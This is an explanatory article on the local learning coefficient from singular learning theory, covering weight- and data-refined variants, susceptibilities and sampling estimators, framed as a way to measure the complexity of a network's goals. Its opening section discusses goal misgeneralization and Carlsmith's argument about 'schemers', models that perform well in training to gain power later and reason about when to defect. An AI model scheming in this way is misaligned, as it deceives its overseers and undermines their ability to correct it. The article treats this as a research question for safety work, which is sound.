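# Measuring the complexity of a neural network's goals with weight-refined and data-refined learning coefficients

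## What is a learning coefficient, and why apply it to a network's goal?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the complexity of a trained neural network by how precisely its adjustable numbers must be set to maintain its performance. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. The LLC is relevant to AI safety because two networks can behave alike throughout training but pursue different goals in new situations.

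*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) recounts the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers intended. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. The agent learned to move right rather than to reach the coin, as became clear when the coin was placed elsewhere. Both rules score perfectly on the training levels, so performance in training cannot explain why the agent learned one rather than the other.

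### Arguments from simplicity

A common answer is that training tends to produce whichever goal is simpler. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examined this answer for the case that worries safety researchers most, a "schemer", which is a model that performs well in training as a means of gaining power later. The argument is roughly that many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, but only a few would make it do what its trainers specified. The simplest goal in the larger group is likely to be simpler than any in the smaller one, so if training favors simple goals, it is more likely to produce a schemer.

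Carlsmith found discussions of this kind "often problematically vague" about what simplicity is. One meaning, which he took from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, is how long the network's algorithm would be if it were rewritten in a language such as Python. That length depends on the choice of language. Carlsmith leaned towards another meaning, which he called parameter simplicity and which concerns how many of its parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Parameters are at least a resource that training actually has available. He left open how to measure parameter simplicity.

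Carlsmith made a rough estimate. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters, devotes at most 1% of them to concepts about as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up a million parameters or fewer. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, if only to understand what its trainers want, so what matters is the number of extra parameters needed to turn a concept the network already has into a goal. If the network holds 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to label any one of them. At one parameter per bit, and if the simplest goal that avoids scheming has a label of about average length, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion of the network. Carlsmith doubted that anyone should rely on the picture behind this estimate, in which a goal is a pointer to an entry in a database of concepts. The argument therefore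 depends on how many parameters a simpler goal saves, which could be a large or negligible number and which nobody in the debate had measured.

The LLC is a candidate for that measurement, since it works directly on the network's parameters and needs no translation into code.

### Weights, loss and singular models

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of numbers called weights (the "parameters" of the previous paragraphs). The loss measures the network's errors on some body of data, and lower is better. If the network has d weights, each possible setting of them is a point in a d-dimensional space. The loss landscape is the surface whose height above each point is the loss at that setting. Ordinary training, by gradient descent, starts somewhere in the landscape and takes many small steps downhill.

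Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps a distribution over all weight settings instead of settling on one. It starts with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each setting, and multiplies that plausibility by the probability the setting gave to the observed data. The resulting distribution is the posterior. It gives more probability to regions with low loss, and also to regions where low-loss settings fill a large volume.

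Classical statistics deals mostly with regular models. In a regular model, every setting of the parameters produces a different distribution over outputs, and the Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply those distributions change as the parameters move, is positive definite everywhere. Near the best setting, the loss therefore rises quadratically in all directions. Models that break either condition, including neural networks, are singular. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, give a familiar example. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones to zero, dividing the weights coming into a layer by a positive number and multiplying the weights going out by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Levine mentions that if the weights leading out of a unit are all zero, the weights leading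 into it can take any values. The best settings therefore form curves and surfaces, often with crossings and cusps, rather than the single point found in a regular model.

The number of weights is a bad guide to a network's complexity. In a regular model, each parameter constrains the fit, and the standard penalty for complexity is proportional to the number of parameters. In a network, many combinations of weights have no effect on the fit. Levine cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that large networks can reach zero error even on labels that are pure noise, and that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labeling of n points, where d is here the number of input dimensions. A bound based on the number of parameters cannot explain why the same networks also predict well when the labels are real.

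### Complexity as shrinking volume

Take a trained network whose weights sit at a local minimum of the loss, and allow a small excess loss ε. Some of the nearby weight settings have a loss within ε of the minimum. Call the volume they fill V(ε). As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks too, and the LLC, written λ, says how fast. The recipe is to halve the allowed excess loss, see by what factor the volume falls, and take minus the logarithm of that factor to base 2:

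λ = −log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ], in the limit as ε goes to 0.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) states the definition in this form. λ is the number of additional bits of precision needed in the weights to halve an error that is already small. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also gives this interpretation.

For a single weight w with loss w², the settings with loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε, a length of 2√ε. Halving ε multiplies that length by 1/√2, and the learning coefficient is minus the base-2 logarithm of that factor, which is 1/2. The loss w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on w, halving ε removes no settings and the coefficient is 0. If the loss is the sum of the squares of d weights, the settings with loss below ε fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is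 proportional to ε^(d/2), so the coefficient is d/2.

| Loss near the minimum | Volume of settings within ε | Share left after halving ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 71% | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 84% | 1/4 |
| independent of w | constant | 100% | 0 |
| w₁² + … + w_d² | proportional to ε^(d/2) | 2^(−d/2) | d/2 |
| w₁² w₂⁴ | roughly proportional to ε^(1/4) | about 84% | 1/4 |

The last row, an example that Lau and colleagues use, is properly singular. Its loss is zero along both axes, and the flatter of the two valleys sets the rate. Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that the coefficients add when the loss is a sum of parts that involve separate weights. So a network with ten weights, of which six act quadratically, two act through a fourth power and two do nothing, has λ = 3 + 1/2 + 0 =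 3.5. Halving the tolerance divides its volume of good settings by about 11. If all ten weights were quadratic, it would divide the volume by 32.

For models in general, Watanabe's theory gives the volume near a minimum as approximately

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is usually of minor importance. (Levine's example of m = 2 is the loss a²b², whose two valleys are equally flat and cross at the origin.) The exponent λ is d/2 in a regular model and, where the prior is positive, never more than that in a singular one.

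The LLC depends only on the exponent, so the losses w² and 100w² both have an LLC of 1/2, even though the second has a valley ten times narrower. The difference in steepness goes into c. This is a real restriction, since the narrower valley demands more precision at any particular tolerance. In exchange, the LLC does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates near the minimum leaves it unchanged, which is not true of measures of curvature. Curvature also misses differences that the LLC captures. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, point out that the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, shows how many directions lack curvature but does not distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power from one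 in which it never rises.

Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in 2001 as a single number for a whole model and a given source of data. Lau and colleagues made it local by measuring volume only in a small neighborhood of the solution that training reached. The global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones among the best solutions. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the useful version for questions about goals, because two solutions of the same network on the same data can have different LLCs. The LLC also depends on the data, since the data define the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the LLC as a measure of a network's "effective local complexity".

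Exact learning coefficients are known for few networks. Miki Aoyagi derived them for deep linear networks, which stack layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. Furman and Lau evaluated her formula for many such networks, drawn at random, with between 2 and 800 hidden layers. The coefficient fell as depth increased even though the number of weights rose, so parameter count is an unreliable guide to it. For networks with a nonlinear hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, shows that at certain points of polynomial networks the coefficient is half the number of parameters that remain after subtracting the architecture's symmetries. No comparable formula exists for a large language model, so researchers estimate its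 LLC by sampling weight settings near the trained ones.

### The free energy formula

The volume of good settings matters to a Bayesian learner because the posterior adds up plausibility over whole regions. Suppose the learner has seen n examples. To find the weight of a small region around a solution, one integrates the prior times exp(−nL) over that region, where L is the average loss on the examples. The free energy F of the region is the negative logarithm of this integral, so a lower free energy means a larger share of the posterior. Watanabe proved that as n grows, and under some technical conditions,

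F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded,

with L now standing for the loss at the solution itself and λ and m for the solution's own LLC and multiplicity.

The first term is the total loss over the data, and it grows in proportion to n. The second, λ log n, is a penalty for needing precise parameter settings. Roughly, n examples are enough to rule out settings whose excess loss is much above 1/n. The remaining settings fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n. In a regular model this term becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to compare models. The third term is a small correction, since log log n is only about 2.6 for a million examples, while log n is about 13.8.

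When two solutions have exactly the same loss, the first terms cancel and the posterior favors the solution with the lower LLC. Ignoring smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in its favor is the difference between the two LLCs times log n. With a million examples and LLCs of 10 and 12, the odds are about a trillion to one. When the losses differ even slightly, the term proportional to n eventually dominates, so with enough data the posterior favors the solution with the lower loss, even if its LLC is higher.

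This tie-break connects the theory to simplicity arguments about goals, because "move right" and "go to the coin" tie on the training levels and the theorem describes what breaks such ties. Two limits matter for this use. First, the theorem concerns Bayesian learners, and Wang and Murfet are explicit that its extension to gradient descent is a hypothesis with some evidence behind it. Second, it does not cover new kinds of situations. In the simplest setting, where the model can represent the truth exactly, the theory gives an expected prediction error of about λ/n for the Bayesian learner, but only on fresh data from the same source as the training data. As Levine remarks, nothing in the theory guarantees that the favored solution is the intended behavior rather than a shortcut that matches it on the training data.

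### Not the length of a description

"Move right" is also shorter to say than "go to the coin", but that doesn't imply that it has the lower LLC.

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) made this point against writers who had presented the theory as an explanation of why neural networks find simple solutions. He constructed a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials of degree four. The theory applies fully to this model, but the model's bias runs against any ordinary sense of which polynomial is the more natural guess. A reply posted beneath the critique agreed that the LLC and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output) measure different things. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify something in absolute terms, while the LLC measures the information needed to refine an almost correct setting of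 the weights in one particular model.

Lau and colleagues, partly in response to Skalse, built a smaller example that one can check by hand. Let f₁ be a very simple function, such as the one that returns its input unchanged, and let f₂ be a random lookup table. A model with a single weight w between 0 and 1 blends them:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x).

If the data come from the lookup table, the best setting is w = 0. Near it, the model's error is proportional to w⁸ and the squared error to w¹⁶, so the LLC is 1/16. If the data come from f₁, the best setting is w = 1. Near it, the error is proportional to the distance from 1 and the squared error is quadratic, so the LLC is 1/2. Measured by the LLC in this model, the random table is eight times simpler than the identity function.

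The example is contrived, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge. The weights of a real network are more like the source code of its function than a dial between two ready-made functions. Skalse also wrote that he expects low coefficients to go with simplicity in neural networks, but he objected that the mathematics does not establish it. In one sense, the LLC is a description length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a sender and a receiver who both know the network's architecture and want to transmit a data set by first transmitting a setting of the weights. They prove that a code exists whose overhead, compared with knowing the true source of the data, is λ log n plus smaller terms. The code gives short codewords to regions that occupy a large volume of weight space, so the length depends on the architecture.

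They also tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher estimated LLCs could generally be compressed less before their loss rose past a set threshold. When compression meant storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over a large part of training. This is decent evidence that the estimates track something like the amount of information the weights hold, though it doesn't show whether a person would call that information simple.

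We therefore can't determine the LLC of a goal like "move right" from the phrase alone, because it depends on the architecture and on how the network receives the coin's position. Levine reports a small related result. In a one-dimensional version of the coin game, with policies that are linear in their inputs, the input encoding determines whether the trained policy follows the coin or the shortcut.

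The LLC gives Carlsmith's question a unit of complexity and a way to weigh complexity against loss. Suppose his 50 extra parameters each acted quadratically on the loss. They would raise the LLC by 25. For a network trained on a trillion tokens (fragments of text), log n is about 27.6, so the free energy would rise by about 690. To a Bayesian learner this difference is overwhelming, even if 50 parameters are a tiny fraction of the network, because the formula depends on the difference between the coefficients, not on its share of the total. But an advantage in loss of less than a billionth of a unit per token would cancel it. Whether a simplicity gap of this size matters therefore depends on how close the training losses are.

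The calculation assumes that the two networks differ only in their goals. Carlsmith doubted that too, because a schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, and that reasoning may need its own parameters. The LLC of a whole network measures the combined complexity of its knowledge, its skills and whatever determines what it pursues. Measuring the goal more directly requires restricting which weights may vary or which data define the loss.

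## What is measured when only some weights or some data are considered?

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced refined LLCs. These follow the same volume-scaling rule as the ordinary LLC, but only a chosen group of weights may vary, or the loss is computed on a chosen dataset, or both. The chosen group of weights, called a component, might be a layer or an attention head, which is a unit in a language model that carries information from one position in a text to another.

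### The definition

Take a trained network with weights w* and split them into a component V and the rest, U, so that w* = (u*, v*). Freeze U at u*. Choose a data distribution q′, which need not be the training distribution q, and write ℓ′ for the average loss on q′. Now collect the settings v of the component, close to v*, whose loss is within a tolerance t of the trained network's:

vol(t) = volume of { v near v* : |ℓ′(u*, v) − ℓ′(u*, v*)| < t }.

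The refined LLC says how fast this volume shrinks:

λ(w*; V, q′) = −log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ], in the limit as t goes to 0.

If q′ is the training distribution, this is the weight-refined LLC. If V contains all the weights, it is the data-refined LLC. If both hold, it is the ordinary LLC.

Wang and colleagues interpret the weight-refined LLC as the amount of information a component holds about all the patterns in the training data. Refining by data as well restricts this to the patterns in q′. As with the ordinary LLC, "information" means bits of precision, but here they are counted with the rest of the network held fixed.

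### A network with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and training has brought both to 0. Half of the training inputs are of type A, on which the loss is a², and half are of type B, on which the loss is b⁴, so the training loss is (a² + b⁴)/2. Since a and b are separate weights, their coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4 add up to an ordinary LLC of 3/4. We can calculate the refined values in the same way.

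| Weights that may vary | Both types | Type A only | Type B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| a only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The top row shows the ordinary LLC and the two data-refined LLCs. The entry for weight a on type-B data is zero because, with b frozen, changing a does not affect the loss on those inputs. In each row and column, the entries for the parts sum to the entry for the whole, since each weight is used for exactly one type of input.

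Now suppose the loss on each type of input is a², so both types depend only on the weight a. The ordinary LLC and both data-refined LLCs are then 1/2. The two data-refined LLCs add up to 1, twice the ordinary LLC, because each counts the same weight. A data-refined LLC includes everything that the chosen inputs rely on, even if other inputs rely on it too.

Weight-refined LLCs need not add up either. If the loss is (a + b)², only the sum of the weights matters. With b frozen, a must be precise and has a coefficient of 1/2, and the same goes for b with a frozen. But the two together also have a coefficient of only 1/2, since a change in b can cancel an error in a. (When one group of weights multiplies another, the parts can instead add up to less than the whole.)

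This means we can't simply measure the complexity of a network's goal as its LLC on all the data minus its LLC on data that exercise only its abilities. The subtraction works if the goal and the abilities use separate weights that contribute separately to the loss, but whether they do is a large part of what we would want to find out.

### The local-minimum condition

The definition requires that, within some neighborhood of v*, no setting of the component has a lower loss on q′ than v* has. Changing the data can violate this condition, but refining by weights alone cannot, because if no small change to the full set of weights lowers the training loss, then no small change to some of them does.

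Suppose a network has a single weight a, with a loss of (a − 1)² on type-A inputs and (a + 1)² on type-B inputs. On an even mixture the average loss is a² + 1, so training settles at a = 0, where the ordinary LLC is 1/2. On type-A inputs alone, a = 0 is not a minimum, because moving a towards 1 lowers the loss. Near 0 the loss is almost a straight line with a slope of −2, so the settings within t of the current loss fill a length of about t. Halving t halves that length, so the formula gives 1. It gives 1 at any point where the loss has a slope, however many weights the network has, so the result does not measure complexity. Practical estimates use the average excess loss of nearby settings, and they can be negative at such a point because some of those settings have a lower loss than the trained one.

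Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to check whether a real network is at a minimum, and that it probably is not in the middle of training, when they took many of their measurements.

The agent that learned to move right instead of going to the coin may not meet this condition. It does badly on levels where moving right doesn't lead to the coin, and some small change to its weights would probably improve its performance there. A data-refined LLC is therefore most likely to be undefined on the levels that distinguish the two goals, at least if the loss measures success at what the designers wanted.

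### Changing proportions and removing types

If the condition holds for each type of input separately, so that no small change to the weights lowers the loss on any type, the exact LLC does not depend on the proportions of the types in the data. In the first example, when a share p of the inputs is type A, the loss is pa² + (1 − p)b⁴, and the exact LLC is 3/4 whether p is 50% or 99%.

This holds in general. Changing the mixture from 50:50 to 90:10, for example, multiplies type A's contribution to the excess loss by 1.8 and type B's by 0.2. Neither contribution can be negative, so the total at any nearby setting of the weights changes by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8. The volume of settings with excess loss within t under the new mixture therefore lies between the volumes within t/1.8 and 5t under the old one. Multiplying the tolerance by a constant does not affect how fast the volume shrinks,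 so the LLC stays the same, just as w² and 100w² have the same LLC.

Removing a type is different because it multiplies that type's contribution by zero. In the first example, removing all type-B inputs lowers the coefficient from 3/4 to 1/2, however rare they were. In the second example, both types rely on the same weight, so removing one doesn't change the coefficient. Removal can never raise the exact coefficient, because dropping a term that is never negative can't make an acceptable setting unacceptable.

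When the data distribution changes, a network that is optimal on every type keeps its exact LLC unless the change adds or removes a type, and sometimes even then. Wang and Murfet's statement that changing the distribution changes the LLC at each minimum is therefore too strong for exact coefficients.

Wang and colleagues predicted that induction heads would have a higher refined LLC on code than on the training data as a whole. These attention heads complete a repeated phrase by copying what followed it earlier in the text, and code is full of repetition. Their estimates agreed with the prediction. But if code is one of the types in the training mixture, and the heads are at a minimum on every type, the exact coefficient on code cannot exceed the one on the mixture. Either the heads were not at such a minimum, or the estimates depended on how common a pattern is as well as whether it occurs.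 The second, at least, is to be expected, because sampling works at a finite tolerance, where proportions matter.

### Which patterns in the data affect an estimate

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) offers a theory of which patterns affect an estimate for models that predict text. It starts from a table with a column for every possible context x, a row for every possible continuation y, and the probability of y given x in each cell. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, writes this table as a sum of simple patterns, called modes. Each mode pairs a weighted group of contexts with a weighted group of continuations and has a strength, its singular value.

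The simplest mode is a pair of sequences, x and y, where y always follows x and never follows anything else. Its singular value is the square root of the probability of x, so if x has a probability of one in a million, the singular value is 0.001. Modes in real text are messier. In the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, one strong mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". Another links contexts such as an opening bracket followed by a Roman numeral to a closing bracket.

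Chen and Murfet then discard all modes weaker than some cutoff and take the probability distribution closest to the original that can be built from the rest. They call this the effective true distribution. Their main theorem gives conditions under which an LLC estimate cannot tell it apart from the real one. Suppose that, at every setting the sampler visits, discarding the weak modes changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. Then, with high probability and for large enough samples, the two LLC estimates differ by less than roughly

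nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

Here nβ is the weight that the sampler gives to the loss, and γ is the strength with which it pulls settings back towards the trained ones. Q and M are upper limits on how fast the loss and its gradient can change from one setting to another. (The formula assumes a constant step size and leaves out terms that can be made as small as one likes.)

A is plausibly small for weak modes, because a network can memorize only a limited number of rare pairs. Once it reaches that limit, small changes to its weights may do little to help it learn more of them. The assumption about M is harder to defend. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, values used for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the theorem requires M to be below 30. Chen and Murfet could find no curvature measurements for large transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For an image-recognition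 network with only 270,000 parameters, they cite an estimated maximum curvature of 150, which would violate the requirement. The proof also requires large batches of data at each sampling step, but in practice the batches are small. The theorem therefore supports the idea of an effective distribution but does not establish it for the models that researchers measure.

If the idea is right, it helps with the local-minimum problem. A language model in the middle of training could still lower its loss, but perhaps only by learning new patterns. If the LLC estimate is insensitive to those patterns, the model may be at a minimum of the loss that the estimate reflects. Chen and Murfet present this as a partial explanation of why LLC estimates for language models behave as well as they do.

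The theory also gives a meaning to the inverse temperature β, which researchers had mostly treated as a technical setting. The bound above grows with β, so keeping it equally small at a higher β requires smaller A and B, which means discarding fewer modes. Raising β therefore brings weaker patterns into the estimate. This matters for any goal that affects a network's outputs only in rare situations, because its contribution could be too weak to appear in the estimate at a given β even if the exact coefficient includes it in full.

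### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC describes a component on one fixed distribution. Baker, Wang and colleagues (*Structural Inference*, 2025) define a component's susceptibility as its response to a slight shift in the distribution. The name is an analogy with physics, where magnetic susceptibility is the response of a material's magnetization to a weak external field.

Start with the training distribution q and mix in a small share h of another distribution q′:

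q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′.

For a component C, let φ_C be the excess training loss when only the weights in C move away from their trained values. Its average over the posterior, multiplied by nβ, is the usual estimate of the component's weight-refined LLC. Writing ⟨φ_C⟩_h for the average under the posterior that belongs to q_h, the susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩_h / dh, at h = 0.

Computing this does not require a new posterior for each shift. The posterior weight of a setting is proportional to exp(−nβL_h) times the prior, where L_h = L + h(L′ − L), and L and L′ are the losses on q and q′. Differentiating with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβ(L′ − L), and keeping the total probability at 1 subtracts a product of averages. What remains is a covariance under the original posterior:

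χ = −Cov[ φ_C, L′ − L ].

A single batch of sampled settings can therefore be used for many different shifts. The same samples also give a susceptibility for each individual example, −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L], where ℓ_xy is the loss on predicting token y after context x. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) explains that these values average to zero over the training distribution, and that their average over q′ is the susceptibility to a shift towards q′. Baker and colleagues checked this in a language model with 3 million parameters. For every attention head and data set, they compared the average over single tokens with the directly estimated response to a 10% admixture. The two had a correlation of 0.96, and the line of best fit had a slope of 9.8, compared with a predicted 10.

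The shift has to be small because the trained weights may not be at a minimum of the loss on q′ if q′ is very different from the training data. The choice of q′ matters in a data-refined LLC for the same reason. Baker and colleagues therefore mix in only a little of q′. They also warn against comparing the sizes of susceptibilities across different shifts, since the scale of h is arbitrary and a susceptibility can be larger simply because q′ is further from the training data.

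### Reading the sign

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct interpretation of a susceptibility's sign. A positive susceptibility means that the shift increases the component's effective complexity, and a negative one means that the shift decreases it.

Baker and colleagues interpret the sign differently for single tokens, after subtracting each component's average. A negative value means that changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely. They call this expression, because the component helps to predict the token. A positive value means that such changes tend to make the token more likely. They call this suppression, because the component was making the token less likely.

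Shifting towards data that a component helps to predict can give a negative susceptibility even when the component's exact LLC does not change, because the new data hold its weights more tightly. Suppose a network has one weight, a, and a training loss of a², and we shift towards data on which the loss is 3a². Errors in a now raise the loss more, so the posterior narrows, the average of a² falls, and the susceptibility is −1/(nβ)². But the exact LLC is 1/2 for every mixture of the two kinds of data, since only the steepness of the loss has changed. The two measures differ because φ_C still measures excess loss on the original data. An LLC for the shifted data would use the shifted loss, and the extra steepness would exactly cancel the narrowing. Baker and colleagues do let φ_C change with h when they derive the link to refined LLCs, and they describe the susceptibility more loosely as "a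 kind of" rate of change.

The sign of a response can still support predictions. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on random 16 × 16 grids of filled and empty sites, each containing a connected path of filled sites from bottom to top. They varied how densely the grids were filled and measured the response of the model's loss, counting only the contribution of sites that had to be filled for the path to exist. The response was positive at every density they tried. They took this to mean that sparser grids make it easier to learn about paths, and when they retrained the model on data weighted towards sparser grids, it did learn to produce paths faster. Although they tracked the loss of the whole model rather than that of a component, the retraining was a real test because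 it could have contradicted their prediction.

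## How are these coefficients estimated, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Researchers estimate LLCs, ordinary or refined, by making small random changes to a trained network's weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The method takes little enough compute to use on networks with billions of weights. But the result depends on several settings the researcher has to choose, and for most networks nobody knows the true value.

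### From volume to an average loss

Suppose we draw weight settings near the trained weights w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβK). Here K is a setting's excess loss over the loss at w*, n is the number of examples and β is the inverse temperature. If the volume of settings with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, then the volume with excess loss close to K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The excess losses we draw therefore have a density proportional to K^(λ−1) exp(−nβK). This is a gamma distribution, a standard family in statistics, and its mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ recovers the LLC:

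λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*).

Lau and colleagues derived this estimator from the free energy formula. Dropping the formula's smaller terms gives λ = (F − nL)/log n, but F is hard to compute. Watanabe had shown that the average of nL over sampled settings matches F to leading order when β = 1/log n, so they substituted that average for F.

Sampling from all of weight space would bring in distant solutions. Lau and colleagues therefore penalize distance from the trained weights, so that the probability of a setting w is proportional to

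exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where γ is the localization strength. They sample from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent:

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a small batch of data and compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at w.
3. Change w by −(ε/2)[nβg + γ(w − w*)], where ε is the step size, and add random noise with variance ε to each weight.
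4. Record the batch's loss and repeat from step 2. One such run is called a chain.
5. Discard an initial stretch of the chain if necessary (the burn-in), average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

For a weight-refined LLC, the change in step 3 applies only to the chosen component. For a data-refined LLC, all the batches come from the chosen data distribution. Each sampling step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step.

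### What the settings do

The step size has to suit both the steep and the flat directions of the loss landscape. If it is too small, the chain barely leaves w* and the estimate is close to zero, while if it is too large, the chain overshoots in steep directions and may diverge. Even a stable step size introduces some bias. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculated this bias for the loss u², whose exact LLC is 0.5. If each step, before noise is added, removes 10% of the distance to the minimum, the long-run estimate is 0.526, and at 20% it is 0.556. No general formula exists, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists the size of this bias as an open problem.

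The inverse temperature β controls how far the loss can rise above its value at w* during sampling, since the typical excess loss is λ/(nβ). With a million examples, setting β = 1/log n would make nβ about 72,000. In their study of attention heads, Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30, which lets the loss rise much further. A low nβ also makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the loss at w*, because these are multiplied by nβ. An error of 0.001 changes the estimate by 0.03 when nβ is 30 and by 72 when it is 72,000.

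Each chain must be long enough for the sampler to spread out from w*. Wang and colleagues ran four chains of 200 steps each, with a step size of 0.001, a localization strength of 200 and no burn-in. With these settings, the pull towards w* removes 10% of a weight's displacement at every step, so even a weight that has no effect on the loss reaches its typical spread within a few dozen steps. Weaker localization or smaller steps would require longer chains.

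### How localization biases an estimate

Suppose a network has one weight, a, which affects only a share p of the inputs. The loss on those inputs is a², so the average loss is pa². The exact LLC is 1/2 for every p above zero.

Now estimate it with nβ = 100 and γ = 100. The sampling distribution is proportional to exp(−100pa² − 50a²), a normal distribution with variance 1/(200p + 100). The average excess loss is p times this variance, and multiplying by nβ gives

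λ̂ = 100p / (200p + 100).

With a perfect sampler and unlimited data, the estimate is 0.32 when p is 0.9, 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.08 when p is 0.1. The loss and the localization both hold the weight close to zero, and the localization's share of this constraint grows as the relevant inputs become rarer.

A researcher comparing data sets with p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 could conclude that the weight holds four times as much information about one as about the other, even though the exact coefficients are equal. The error is worse for rare situations. If only 1% of inputs depend on where the coin is, a weight that matters only for those inputs contributes about 0.01 instead of 0.5.

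Raising nβ to 10,000 would bring all three estimates to between 0.47 and 0.50. But the largest stable step size is inversely proportional to nβ, so the chains would have to be about a hundred times longer to explore the flat directions equally well.

The same dependence appears in trained networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a test on one trained model in which only the sampler varied. The estimated LLC had a log-linear relationship with the localization strength γ at each of several step sizes, with no plateau to suggest a natural choice of γ.

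### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are the main test case, because Aoyagi's formula gives their learning coefficients exactly. Furman and Lau generated such networks at random, with up to 100 million weights, and found that SGLD estimates closely followed the theoretical values. They also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that computes gradients on all the data, using a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units and between 100 and 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates, which suggests that using small batches did little harm, at least in a network of that size.

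In the test on linear networks, Furman and Lau estimated the LLC at a randomly chosen solution, where the true value could be higher than the one Aoyagi's formula gives. The formula gives the global coefficient, which is the lowest LLC among the best solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this mismatch by constructing solutions whose LLCs they could calculate. They tested five samplers at the solutions with the lowest LLC, using networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million weights. They also tested more typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

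Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the solutions with the lowest LLC, which exaggerates the difference between simple and complex solutions.

A variant called RMSProp-SGLD takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often put pairs of networks in the right order, although it overestimated the LLC at typical solutions. Its failures are also easy to see, because when the step size is too large, its estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum of half the number of weights by orders of magnitude. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that in a four-layer language model, where no true values were available, plain SGLD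 could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without any obvious warning.

Later work has largely adopted this variant. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrowed down its sampler settings by matching estimates to the known LLCs of deep linear networks, and also found RMSProp-SGLD superior. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses it with a step size of one ten-millionth to estimate susceptibilities in Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion weights. There is no exact value to match for a model of that size.

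No general theorem guarantees that the samplers work. Existing proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution assume limits on how fast the gradient grows away from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland showed that deep linear networks violate these limits, because the loss of a network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N. They regard the success of local sampling as an unexplained empirical fact. They also point out that deep linear networks do not show every kind of degeneracy that learning models can have, so good results there may not carry over to other models.

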